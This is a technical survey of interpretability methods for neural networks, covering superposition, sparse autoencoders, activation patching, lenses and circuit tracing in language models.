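The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of the input as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it as a sum. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are active with strengths x₁, x₂, x₃, …, the layer's vector is

h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

where wᵢ is the direction for feature i. A feature may be a complicated function of the input, because only the step from strengths to vector has to be linear. Such a code suits a neural network, since a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum and can pick out a feature in one step.

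Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave a formal version for concepts with two values, such as male and female. They used pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", and separated three statements that people often run together:

- The differences within all the pairs lie along one direction.
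- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a fixed steering vector to the representation changes the concept.

The probe's direction and the steering vector can differ. A language model's final step depends only on dot products between a context vector and a vector for each possible next token. If we stretch all the token vectors tenfold along one axis and shrink the context vectors to match, every prediction stays the same but the angles between directions change, so the predictions alone don't determine which directions are perpendicular. Park and colleagues chose a new "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and showed that it converts probe directions into steering vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations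 they treat as the same.

Park and colleagues found linear representations in Llama 2 for gender, plurals, translation and other concepts. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that the theory covers only the last layer. They also cite work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which weakens perpendicularity as evidence. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the definition to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts.

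The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak one is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim can be tested only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the test data. GloVe word vectors, for example, solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("man is to king as woman is to …") but under 30% in a larger one. In two language models, researchers found linear representations of country–capital relations but not of rarer pairings such as company and CEO.

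### Three features in two units

Suppose a layer of two units has to hold three features. We can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. To read a feature, we take the dot product of the layer's vector with the feature's direction and apply a ReLU, which turns negative values into 0.

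| Active features | Layer's vector | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, and 2 at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The ReLU recovers a single feature exactly, because all the interference is negative. Two features come back at half strength, and three cancel out.

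In the third row, the weaker feature is missing from the readout but still present in the layer. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same arrangement for red, green and blue in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, and note that the two numbers determine the colour as long as at most two of the three are present. A more powerful decoder could therefore find the missing feature. No decoder could do so with all three present, because a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) gives the same vector as a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0).

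### Why rare features can share space

Suppose each of the three features is on with probability p, independently of the others, and has strength 1 when it is on. The layer could instead give two features a unit each and drop the third. The best guess for the dropped feature is its average, p, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p).

With the triangle, the squared error is ½ when two features are on and 3 when all three are on. The expected error is

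3p²(1 − p) × ½ + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

| Probability that a feature is on | Error if one feature is dropped | Error with the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.00015 |

Suppose a layer has two dimensions for three features, each active with probability p. Dropping one feature adds an error of about p. Keeping all three, arranged as a triangle, causes interference only when two features are active at once, which adds an error of about p². Below p = 1/3, the triangle gives the smaller error. Elhage and colleagues use the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions.

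It depends on the nonlinearity. For a purely linear readout, they give the loss for equally important features as

Σᵢ (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_(i≠j) (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from interference. Dropping one of the three features adds 1 to the first sum. The triangle adds 1.5 to the second, because it has six ordered pairs of features, each with a squared dot product of 0.25. A linear network therefore has a lower loss if it drops one feature, however rare the features are.

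Wide layers have much more room than this example suggests. A space with d dimensions holds only d perpendicular directions, but it holds a great many that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions overlap by more than ε (in either sign) with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Since n directions form about n²/2 pairs, we expect fewer than one excessive overlap as long as

n < e^(dε²/4)

With 4,096 units, this allows about 28,000 directions if the overlaps have to stay below 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if they only have to stay below 0.2.

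### Phase changes in the toy model

To see whether training finds such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and restore artificial features:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, and b contains an adjustable constant for each feature. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. Errors on more important features counted for more in the loss.

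With five features and two units, the number of features the network stored depended on how often they were zero. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% zeros, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

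Elhage and colleagues studied the transition in an even smaller case, with two features and one unit. The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. They calculated the loss of each option for every combination of sparsity and relative importance. The best option switches abruptly where its loss crosses that of another option, as it does at p = 1/3 in the example above. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. Trained networks switched at roughly the same values of sparsity and importance as the calculation predicted.

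A larger network, with 400 equal features and 30 units, showed more of these jumps. Elhage and colleagues measured each feature's share of a dimension as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature in the triangle has a share of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In the trained networks, the shares clustered at a few fractions that match regular shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair and 2/5 for a pentagon.

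Networks represent features that occur together differently from independent ones. In a network with two groups of ten features, where all the features in a group switched on together, each group got ten nearly perpendicular directions, and the interference occurred between the groups. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. If two features always occurred together and the layer had too few dimensions for both, the network stored their sum and discarded their difference.

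Elhage and colleagues thought the neat shapes were probably at least partly a peculiarity of the toy model, because real features differ in frequency and importance. When they made one feature in the pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

### What frame theory and compressed sensing prove

Ivanitskiy and colleagues used frame theory and compressed sensing to study how many features can be active before the readout fails. Frame theory studies sets of vectors with more members than the space has dimensions. Compressed sensing studies how to recover a list of numbers that are mostly zero from a few weighted sums. They simplified the toy model by making each feature either 0 or 1, and required only that the readout be positive for the active features and no others.

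For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap can't be smaller than

μ = √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

The sets that reach this limit are equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions has the same overlap, apart from the sign. The 120-degree triangle is one example, and another has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is +1/7 or −1/7.

When three features are active in that frame, an inactive feature's readout is at most 3/7, which occurs if all three overlaps with it are positive. An active feature's readout is at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold between the two values separates them. With four active features, an inactive feature's readout can reach 4/7 and an active feature's can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination. A threshold is therefore guaranteed to work only for up to three active features. Ivanitskiy and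 colleagues proved that the same reasoning gives the exact limit for every equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1. When there are many more features than units, the limit is about √d/2.

That is the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up with the same sign. For typical combinations, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so the interference from k features grows like √(k/d) instead of k/√d, and many more features can be active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that if each feature is active independently with the same probability, the readout very probably succeeds for up to the order of d/log n active features, provided the directions overlap little and are spread evenly over the space. In their example, the 50-direction frame, the readout correctly identifies a set of six active features, twice the guaranteed number.

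At realistic sizes, the guarantees are loose. For 100,000 random Gaussian directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bounds place the worst-case limit between 3 and 215 active features with at least 90% probability. The theorems also take the directions as given, so they show what a layer could hold but not that training will find such an arrangement. Real features vary in strength and tend to occur together, as fur and ears do, but the proof for typical combinations assumes neither happens.

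### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for one. From a layer's vector h it computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d

The vector f has many more entries than h, often tens of thousands, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. As with a probe, researchers freeze the model and train only the autoencoder, using the layer's vectors for a large collection of text or images. The standard loss is

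‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. The columns of W_d must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking f and enlarging the columns.

A learned feature consists of one entry of f, which gives the feature's strength for an input, and the corresponding column of W_d, which gives its direction in the layer. Training uses no labels, so a learned feature becomes a candidate for a concept only when someone finds a property shared by the inputs that activate it. A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers raised its value, the model's text shifted towards the bridge.

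The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate every active feature. If a feature's true strength is a and the autoencoder's estimate is f, the loss (a − f)² + λf is lowest at f = a − λ/2. Newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU avoid this. TopK keeps the K largest entries and sets the others to zero, while JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

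The encoder's limits can also make the autoencoder misjudge feature strengths, even if it has found the right directions. In the triangle, an ideal encoder unit for feature 1 would output 1 when feature 1 is on, whether alone or with one of the other two, and 0 when it is off. No single ReLU unit can do this, because the only weighted sum that equals 1 in all three "on" cases is a constant, which would also output 1 when feature 1 is off.

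### Following features between layers

Training a separate autoencoder on each layer produces a separate list of features for each layer. A feature that one layer writes to the residual stream usually remains there for many more layers, so it appears in many of the lists. Researchers then have to match the copies by comparing their directions or the inputs that activate them.

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2024, learns one list for several layers at once. Its encoder adds up contributions from all the layers to get a single strength for each feature, and it has a separate decoder for each layer:

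f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_e^ℓ h^ℓ + b_e) and ĥ^ℓ = W_d^ℓ f + b_d^ℓ

A crosscoder's loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the layers and multiplies each feature's penalty by the total length of its decoder vectors. These lengths show which layers contain the feature. If they are 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1 and 0.2 in five successive layers, the feature emerges mainly in the third and has largely gone by the fifth. The vectors' direction can differ between layers, so a crosscoder can follow a feature that rotates. But each feature has only one strength per input, so a crosscoder can't describe a feature that is strong in one layer and weak in the next for some inputs and the reverse for others.

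Connections between features are harder to interpret than the features themselves. If two directions overlap by accident, the weights seem to link unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard these interference weights as a central issue in describing a model's mechanisms in general rather than just for one example.

### How well learned features hold up

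*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares several designs by two measures. Fidelity is the R² of the reconstruction. Stability measures whether the learned directions are distinct enough to tell apart. It uses a condition from compressed sensing, under which combinations of up to K directions stay distinguishable if the largest overlap is below 1/(2K − 1). The stability score is the highest quantile of the measured overlaps and numbers of active features at which the condition holds. The paper calls learned features that do well on both measures "representational atoms". The table gives averages over six layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text.

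| Autoencoder | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (pretrained, 65,000 features) | 76 | 67 |
| ReLU | 75 | 86 |
| TopK, 50 active features | 89 | 39 |
| JumpReLU | 95 | 98 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97 | 99.8 |

BiJumpReLU, the researchers' own design, also has a threshold for negative values. It had the best average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data, and the models included two image generators. A fidelity of 76% leaves about a quarter of the layer's variance unexplained, and later layers may use the missing part. Some of the gap for Gemma Scope probably comes from its training on a broader range of text.

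Across 40 combinations of model, data and design, features from more stable autoencoders tended to be easier to interpret consistently (a rank correlation of 0.71). However, the inner product used to measure the overlaps depends on the learned directions, so the measure differs between autoencoders. A high score also doesn't mean a second training run would find the same directions.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested whether autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn the same features. They trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same data from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those trained with the standard penalty. An unshared feature may still describe something real, but the full set of features an autoencoder learns is one of many possible sets.

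The learned features also depend on the autoencoder's size. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic enlarged theirs in 2023, single features split into several narrower ones. The triangle shows how the standard penalty can favor this. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the layer's vector is w₁ + w₂, which has length 1. Describing it with two learned features incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a new feature for the combination incurs only λ. An autoencoder with spare entries therefore tends to learn separate features for common combinations. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues described a related fault called feature absorption. A feature that seems to detect words starting with "s" may fail to activate for one particular word because a feature for that word already encodes its first letter.

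Features learned by sparse autoencoders have not proved better than ordinary probes for finding a known concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared the two in conditions where these features might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Probes on the autoencoder's features did better on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. Autoencoders are still useful for discovering properties that nobody thought to look for, because a probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples first.

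Even stable features rarely match human concepts one to one. Hu and colleagues compared theirs with HowNet, a database in which experts break word meanings into basic components. A single feature was enough for only about 1% of these components. Most needed more than six, usually from different layers, and components that covered more words tended to need more features. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be why changing one direction often alters only part of a concept or disturbs other concepts.

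### When the true features are recoverable

The dependence on seeds raises the question of whether there is a correct set of features to find. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, give conditions under which there is. In their model, hidden variables called latents generate each input through an invertible function, and the probability of each label depends on weighted sums of the latents. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums that matter, and m the number of units in the network's last layer. They then prove what the best possible representation looks like:

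| Conditions | Best representation |
|---|---|
| m ≥ n′ | The part that affects the output is linear in the latents |
| m < n′ | Generally nonlinear in the latents |
| m = n′ = number of latents, labels generate the latents, units can't be negative, low activity preferred | Each unit holds one latent |
| m ≥ n′, at most k latents active, no two such patterns give the same weighted sums | Mixed, but sparse coding can recover each latent |

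The last row is their explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders. The row above it describes something close to a grandmother cell.

The second row raises a difficulty for the toy model, because Elhage and colleagues required their network to store features as h = Wx, which made the code linear by design. Zhou and Klindt allow any continuous encoder, and the linear code then stops being optimal once the layer is too narrow for its task. They confirmed this in simulations with n′ = 8. Below eight units, a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one, and from eight units upwards both were nearly perfect. Their argument for sparse autoencoders therefore applies where a task depends on only a few weighted sums of many latents, and doesn't cover layers that are too narrow for their task.

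Latents that can be recovered in principle are also not always recovered in practice. When Zhou and Klindt trained the decoder on the true latents, it rebuilt them almost perfectly. Without them, sparse coding reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true latents when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more became active. The proofs assume that training finds the best possible solution. The largest gap, according to Zhou and Klindt, is whether real data has a true set of sparse latents at all, which they say may be a philosophical question.

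### Concepts that need more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the twelve months. They found these circles by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed. One group reconstructed the days and another the months.

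If Monday is at 0 degrees, each following day is another 51.4 degrees around the circle. "Two days later" is then a rotation by 103 degrees, and the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule. No fixed steering vector can move every day to the next, because the direction of the step changes around the circle. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday differ in direction by 154 degrees, so adding the first step to Thursday would move it roughly away from Friday.

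A linear probe could still identify every day perfectly. The dot product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and lower for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Good probe results for all seven days therefore don't rule out a circle. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if it can't be split into independent features or into features that never occur together. The circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other. When they changed the position on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as the models worked out questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, the answers changed accordingly.

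Lee and colleagues list other shapes. Several language models place the numbers in two-digit sums on a spiral. A small recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, stored the token at each position at a different order of magnitude instead of in a different direction, so the positions are nested like the layers of an onion. Whether these are counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis depends on what one accepts as a feature, because, as Elhage and colleagues noted, one can often redescribe a nonlinear code as a linear one with more exotic features.

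In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks text into lines of a fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The vectors for these counts follow a curve that winds through a few dimensions. Attention heads twist this curve relative to the one for the line width, which lets the model estimate how much room is left on the line.

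A curve is probably a good compromise between a straight line and a separate direction for each count. If the counts lay on a straight line, either the vector for 100 would have to be very long or the vectors for 40 and 41 would be hard to tell apart. If each count had its own perpendicular direction, the code would take up a hundred dimensions, and 40 would be no more similar to 41 than to 90. Sparse autoencoders cut the curve into pieces, with each feature active over a range of counts. The list of features doesn't show that the pieces join up, so researchers have to infer this from the angles between the features' directions.

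## Tracing which information produces a decision

A learned feature, like a probe, describes what a layer contains, but a network can leave much of that information unused. In the three-bit example, the simplest decoder reads b₂ from the first layer without error, even though the second layer drops it. To find out which information a decision depends on, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes.

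### Erasing, replacing and blocking

Researchers can erase a concept by removing the direction along which a probe reads it. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, erasure turns the layer's vector h into h − (h·w)w. A new probe often finds the concept again along another direction, so early methods repeated the step many times. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs one step and changes the vectors as little as possible. It makes the average vector the same for every class, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess.

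Linear erasure doesn't affect nonlinear codes. In the scrambled three-bit layer, where the label is the exclusive-or of the two stored bits, the average vector is already (0.5, 0.5) for both values of the label, so LEACE changes nothing and the next layer can still compute the label.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues used repeated erasure to remove grammatical properties from BERT's representations. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property did not predict how much erasing that property damaged BERT's word predictions.

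In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies an internal vector from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient). Suppose the score for the donor's answer minus the score for the recipient's answer is 4 in the donor run and −2 in the recipient run. If patching raises the value in the recipient run to 2.5, the copied vector accounts for (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 75% of the difference between the two runs.

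In a transformer, researchers can also block an attention edge by stopping one position from attending to another. They set the attention score between the two to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. The other weights still have to add up to 1, so removing one source amplifies the rest. If a position gave 60% of its attention to the subject of a sentence, 30% to the first token and 10% to itself, blocking the subject raises the other two shares to 75% and 25%.

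### How interventions mislead

Deleting one of several redundant parts may change nothing even if the network uses them all, as with the two units that both copied the label. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, demonstrated this redundancy in a small language model whose modules exchange messages through a shared channel. When the modules had a second route between them, zeroing the channel suggested that the model hardly needed it, but replacing a message with one from another input showed that the model still used the channel.

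Ordinary patching also can't tell which module does the computing. In He and Wu's task, one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The recipient input puts the football with Jeff, who is in the room, and places Bill in the hospital. The donor input gives the football to Bill and places him in the kitchen. He and Wu copied the first module's message from the donor run into the recipient run and asked where the football was. The answer depends on what the second module does with the message:

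| Answer | What the second module does |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignores the message |
| Kitchen | Forwards an answer that the message already contains |
| Hospital | Takes the name "Bill" from the message and looks him up in its own memory |

A standard patching experiment gives the same result whether a model forwards an answer or looks it up. In He and Wu's four main models, the output matched the lookup prediction in 97% of 2,048 cases with the patch, compared with 0.4% without it. Restoring only the second module's original memory queries reversed the effect in all but one case. Two other models, which differed only in their training data, had the same results for accuracy, deletion and standard patching, even though one forwarded answers and the other looked them up.

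Later layers can also compensate for a deletion. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues deleted attention heads that copy a name into GPT-2 small's answer, and other heads then did part of the copying. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. If a head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and deleting it lowers the final score by only 1, later layers have made up the other 2. The drop in the final score would then underestimate the head's normal contribution.

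An intervention can also put the network into a state that no real input produces. If a unit's value is always between 8 and 10, setting it to zero may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the information the unit holds. Using the average value is usually less disruptive, but it can still produce an unnatural state. For example, if the vectors for the seven days of the week lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which doesn't represent any day.

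Replacing only part of a vector can also mislead, as Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose unit 1 is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, but moving it away from 0 would change the output. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from an input with the concept to one without it. This turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the output changes. The change comes from activating unit 2, but it can look like evidence that the network uses the concept.

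### Bottleneck attribution in bits

In 2020, Karl Schulz and colleagues published a method that adds noise instead of deleting anything. It measures how much information from each region of an image a classifier needs for its decision. They choose a layer and mix each value r with random noise ε:

z = λr + (1 − λ)ε

The noise has the same mean and variance as that unit's values across many images. At λ = 1 the value passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes. The cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of z for this image and the distribution of pure noise, which measures how different the two are. For a unit with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

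½ [ (1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − ln (1 − λ)² ] / ln 2 bits

| Share of the value kept, λ | Cost for r = 1 | Cost for r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.6 bits | 2.1 bits |
| 0.9 | 3.2 bits | 7.9 bits |

As λ approaches 1, the cost grows without limit, as mutual information does in a noiseless network. For each image, the method adjusts all the λ values to minimise

classification loss + β × total bits

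The first term keeps the information that supports the chosen class, and the second removes everything else. Summing the bits over all channels at each position and enlarging the result to the image's size gives a map of how many bits each region provides.

The total is an upper bound on the information that passes, because the calculation treats the units as independent and counts shared information more than once. Schulz and colleagues also showed that the network doesn't need regions with a score close to zero for its decision. The network may still use those regions in normal operation. If an image shows two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", the solution that passes the least information may keep one dog and give the other zero bits.

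The map also depends on β and the layer. Later layers of a convolutional network usually have fewer positions, so their maps are coarser. Each position may also combine information from much of the image.

### Concept sensitivity and the choice of layer

A map of regions can't show whether a classifier recognised a zebra by its stripes or its outline. Been Kim and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test the concept "striped", they collected photographs of striped things and random photographs, then trained a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations at one layer. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the striped side.

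For each zebra photograph, the sensitivity is g·v, where g is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's vector. It is positive if a tiny step along v, towards "striped", would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with positive sensitivity, so 80 out of 100 gives 0.8. Kim and colleagues repeat the test with different sets of random photographs and reject concepts whose scores do not reliably differ from chance. The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a negligible positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

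The TCAV score can differ between layers that hold the same information. Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient is (1, −2) and the concept vector is proportional to (1, 1). The sensitivity is negative (1 − 2 = −1). If the next layer only multiplies the second unit by 10, the gradient there is (1, −0.2), and the concept vector for the same probe boundary is proportional to (1, 0.1). The sensitivity is now positive (1 − 0.02 = 0.98). If every photograph has these gradients, the TCAV score goes from 0 to 1, although the network computes the same function and the probe makes the same classifications.

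The cause is the difference between reading and steering that Park and colleagues described for language models. TCAV takes a direction that works well for reading a concept and treats it as the direction in which the concept varies. Agreement across several layers is therefore better evidence than a high score in one layer, and changing the stripes in actual images would be a more direct test.

### When a prediction forms

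A language model ends by normalising its final vector and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, which gives every possible next token a score. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this step to the vector h at an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens ranks possible next tokens at every layer. In many models, the model's final answer rises in this ranking over the middle and later layers, which suggests that the layers build the prediction gradually. But the lens assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. If an early layer stores the answer along a different direction, the lens does not detect it.

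The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues described in 2023, corrects for this by training a linear map and a constant for each layer, so that the ranking matches the model's final output as closely as possible. It works in some models where the logit lens fails, and its predictions approach the final one more smoothly. However, the trained map may perform some of the computation of the layers it skips.

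In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer when a problem has unspoken intermediate steps. They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which replaces the trained map with an average of derivatives:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The matrix J is an average over 1,000 prompts and over effects on the current and all later positions. The lens scores tokens with softmax(W_U norm(Jh)), so it lists the tokens that the vector h makes the model more likely to produce, at the current position or later. If J is the identity matrix, the lens becomes the logit lens.

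The tuned lens can output a concept before the network has computed it. Suppose one unit, x, is 1 when a text is about France and 0 otherwise, and a later layer sets a second unit, y, which represents "Paris", to 1 if x exceeds 0.5. Across many texts, x predicts y perfectly, so a map trained on the earlier layer outputs "Paris". The derivative of y with respect to x is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, because a tiny change in x doesn't cross the threshold. A lens made of derivatives therefore outputs only "France".

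A lens alone cannot show that a prediction is final. A token can rank first halfway through the network and drop in later layers, and the layers may not use the information the lens reveals.

### One fact through a language model

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention to find out how a model recalls a fact. They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. In one example, the model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". It predicts the answer at the last position, "by", so information about Beats Music has to get there through attention.

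Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to chosen words in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2, or five of GPT-J, and moved this window through the network. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "is owned", lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45% in the layers where the effect was largest. Blocking the subject had its largest effect later, in the middle to upper layers, where the probability fell by up to 60%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

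Before the transfer, the model adds facts about the subject to the representation of the subject's last token, here "Music". Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at this position and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rose with depth to almost half. Cancelling early MLP blocks' updates to this token reduced the share at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%.

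To see when the answer itself moves, they read each attention layer's update to the last position in the same way. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 statements, the answer was the top token of at least one update. Blocking attention in this test gave:

| Positions the last token could not attend to | Statements where attention extracted the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| The subject | 30.2% |
| Everything outside the subject, including itself | 31.5% |
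| Everything except itself and the subject's last token | 44.4% |
| Everything except the first token | 0% |

Attention both forwards the answer and raises its rank. At the subject's position, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, and the attention update raised it to first. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights associate the subject with the answer, so the knowledge isn't confined to the MLP blocks.

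This account covers most but not all of the statements. The lens is only approximate, especially in early layers, and information may have reached other positions before the blocked window. Geva and colleagues also cite evidence that researchers can edit a fact by changing weights in a different place from where such methods locate it, so tracing a fact's flow doesn't establish where to edit it.

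Models also differ in how much attention layers and MLP blocks contribute to factual recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than MLP blocks do.

### Routes and circuits

Blocking experiments need a separate run of the model for every change, and researchers have to decide in advance what to block. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita proposed a method called information flow routes, which needs one ordinary run. It starts at the final prediction and works backwards, keeping only the connections that contribute more than a chosen threshold.

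To score a contribution, they write a vector y as a sum of parts, such as the residual stream and what each attention head adds. The score of part z is

max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

where ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values. They divide each score by the total. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the scores are 4 − 1 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, or 75% and 25%. But if the parts are (5, 0) and (−2, 1), the second scores zero, although it removed 2 from the first unit. The score can therefore miss a part whose job is to erase something.

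The method gives a route for every prediction, but it doesn't test whether the model would fail without that route. The route shows which positions and heads are connected, but not which concepts pass along it.

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, connects learned features instead. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP blocks from sparse features. For a single prompt, they keep the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. The features then affect one another linearly, so a feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 adds 3 to the next feature's input. Researchers then remove weak connections to produce a readable graph.

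In a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to give "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

Anthropic's researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs showed only a small part of the mechanism. The graphs include error terms for whatever the transcoder can't reproduce, and they don't show why the model attends to some tokens and not others. The transcoder could also reach the same output in a different way from the original model, so researchers still need to test the graphs by intervening in the original model.

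### A global workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues applied their J-lens to Claude models to find the concepts used in unspoken reasoning. They compared the results with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when a shared workspace makes it available to all of the brain's many specialised processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the brain's unnoticed adjustments to posture. Gurnee and colleagues claim a functional similarity and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

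Each token has its own lens vector at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can form together. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space carried persistent, abstract content from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, but it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in those layers.

To test whether the model uses this content, researchers swapped a vector's coordinates along two lens vectors, leaving everything perpendicular to both unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After they swapped the coordinates for "spider" and "ant", it answered 6. On 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

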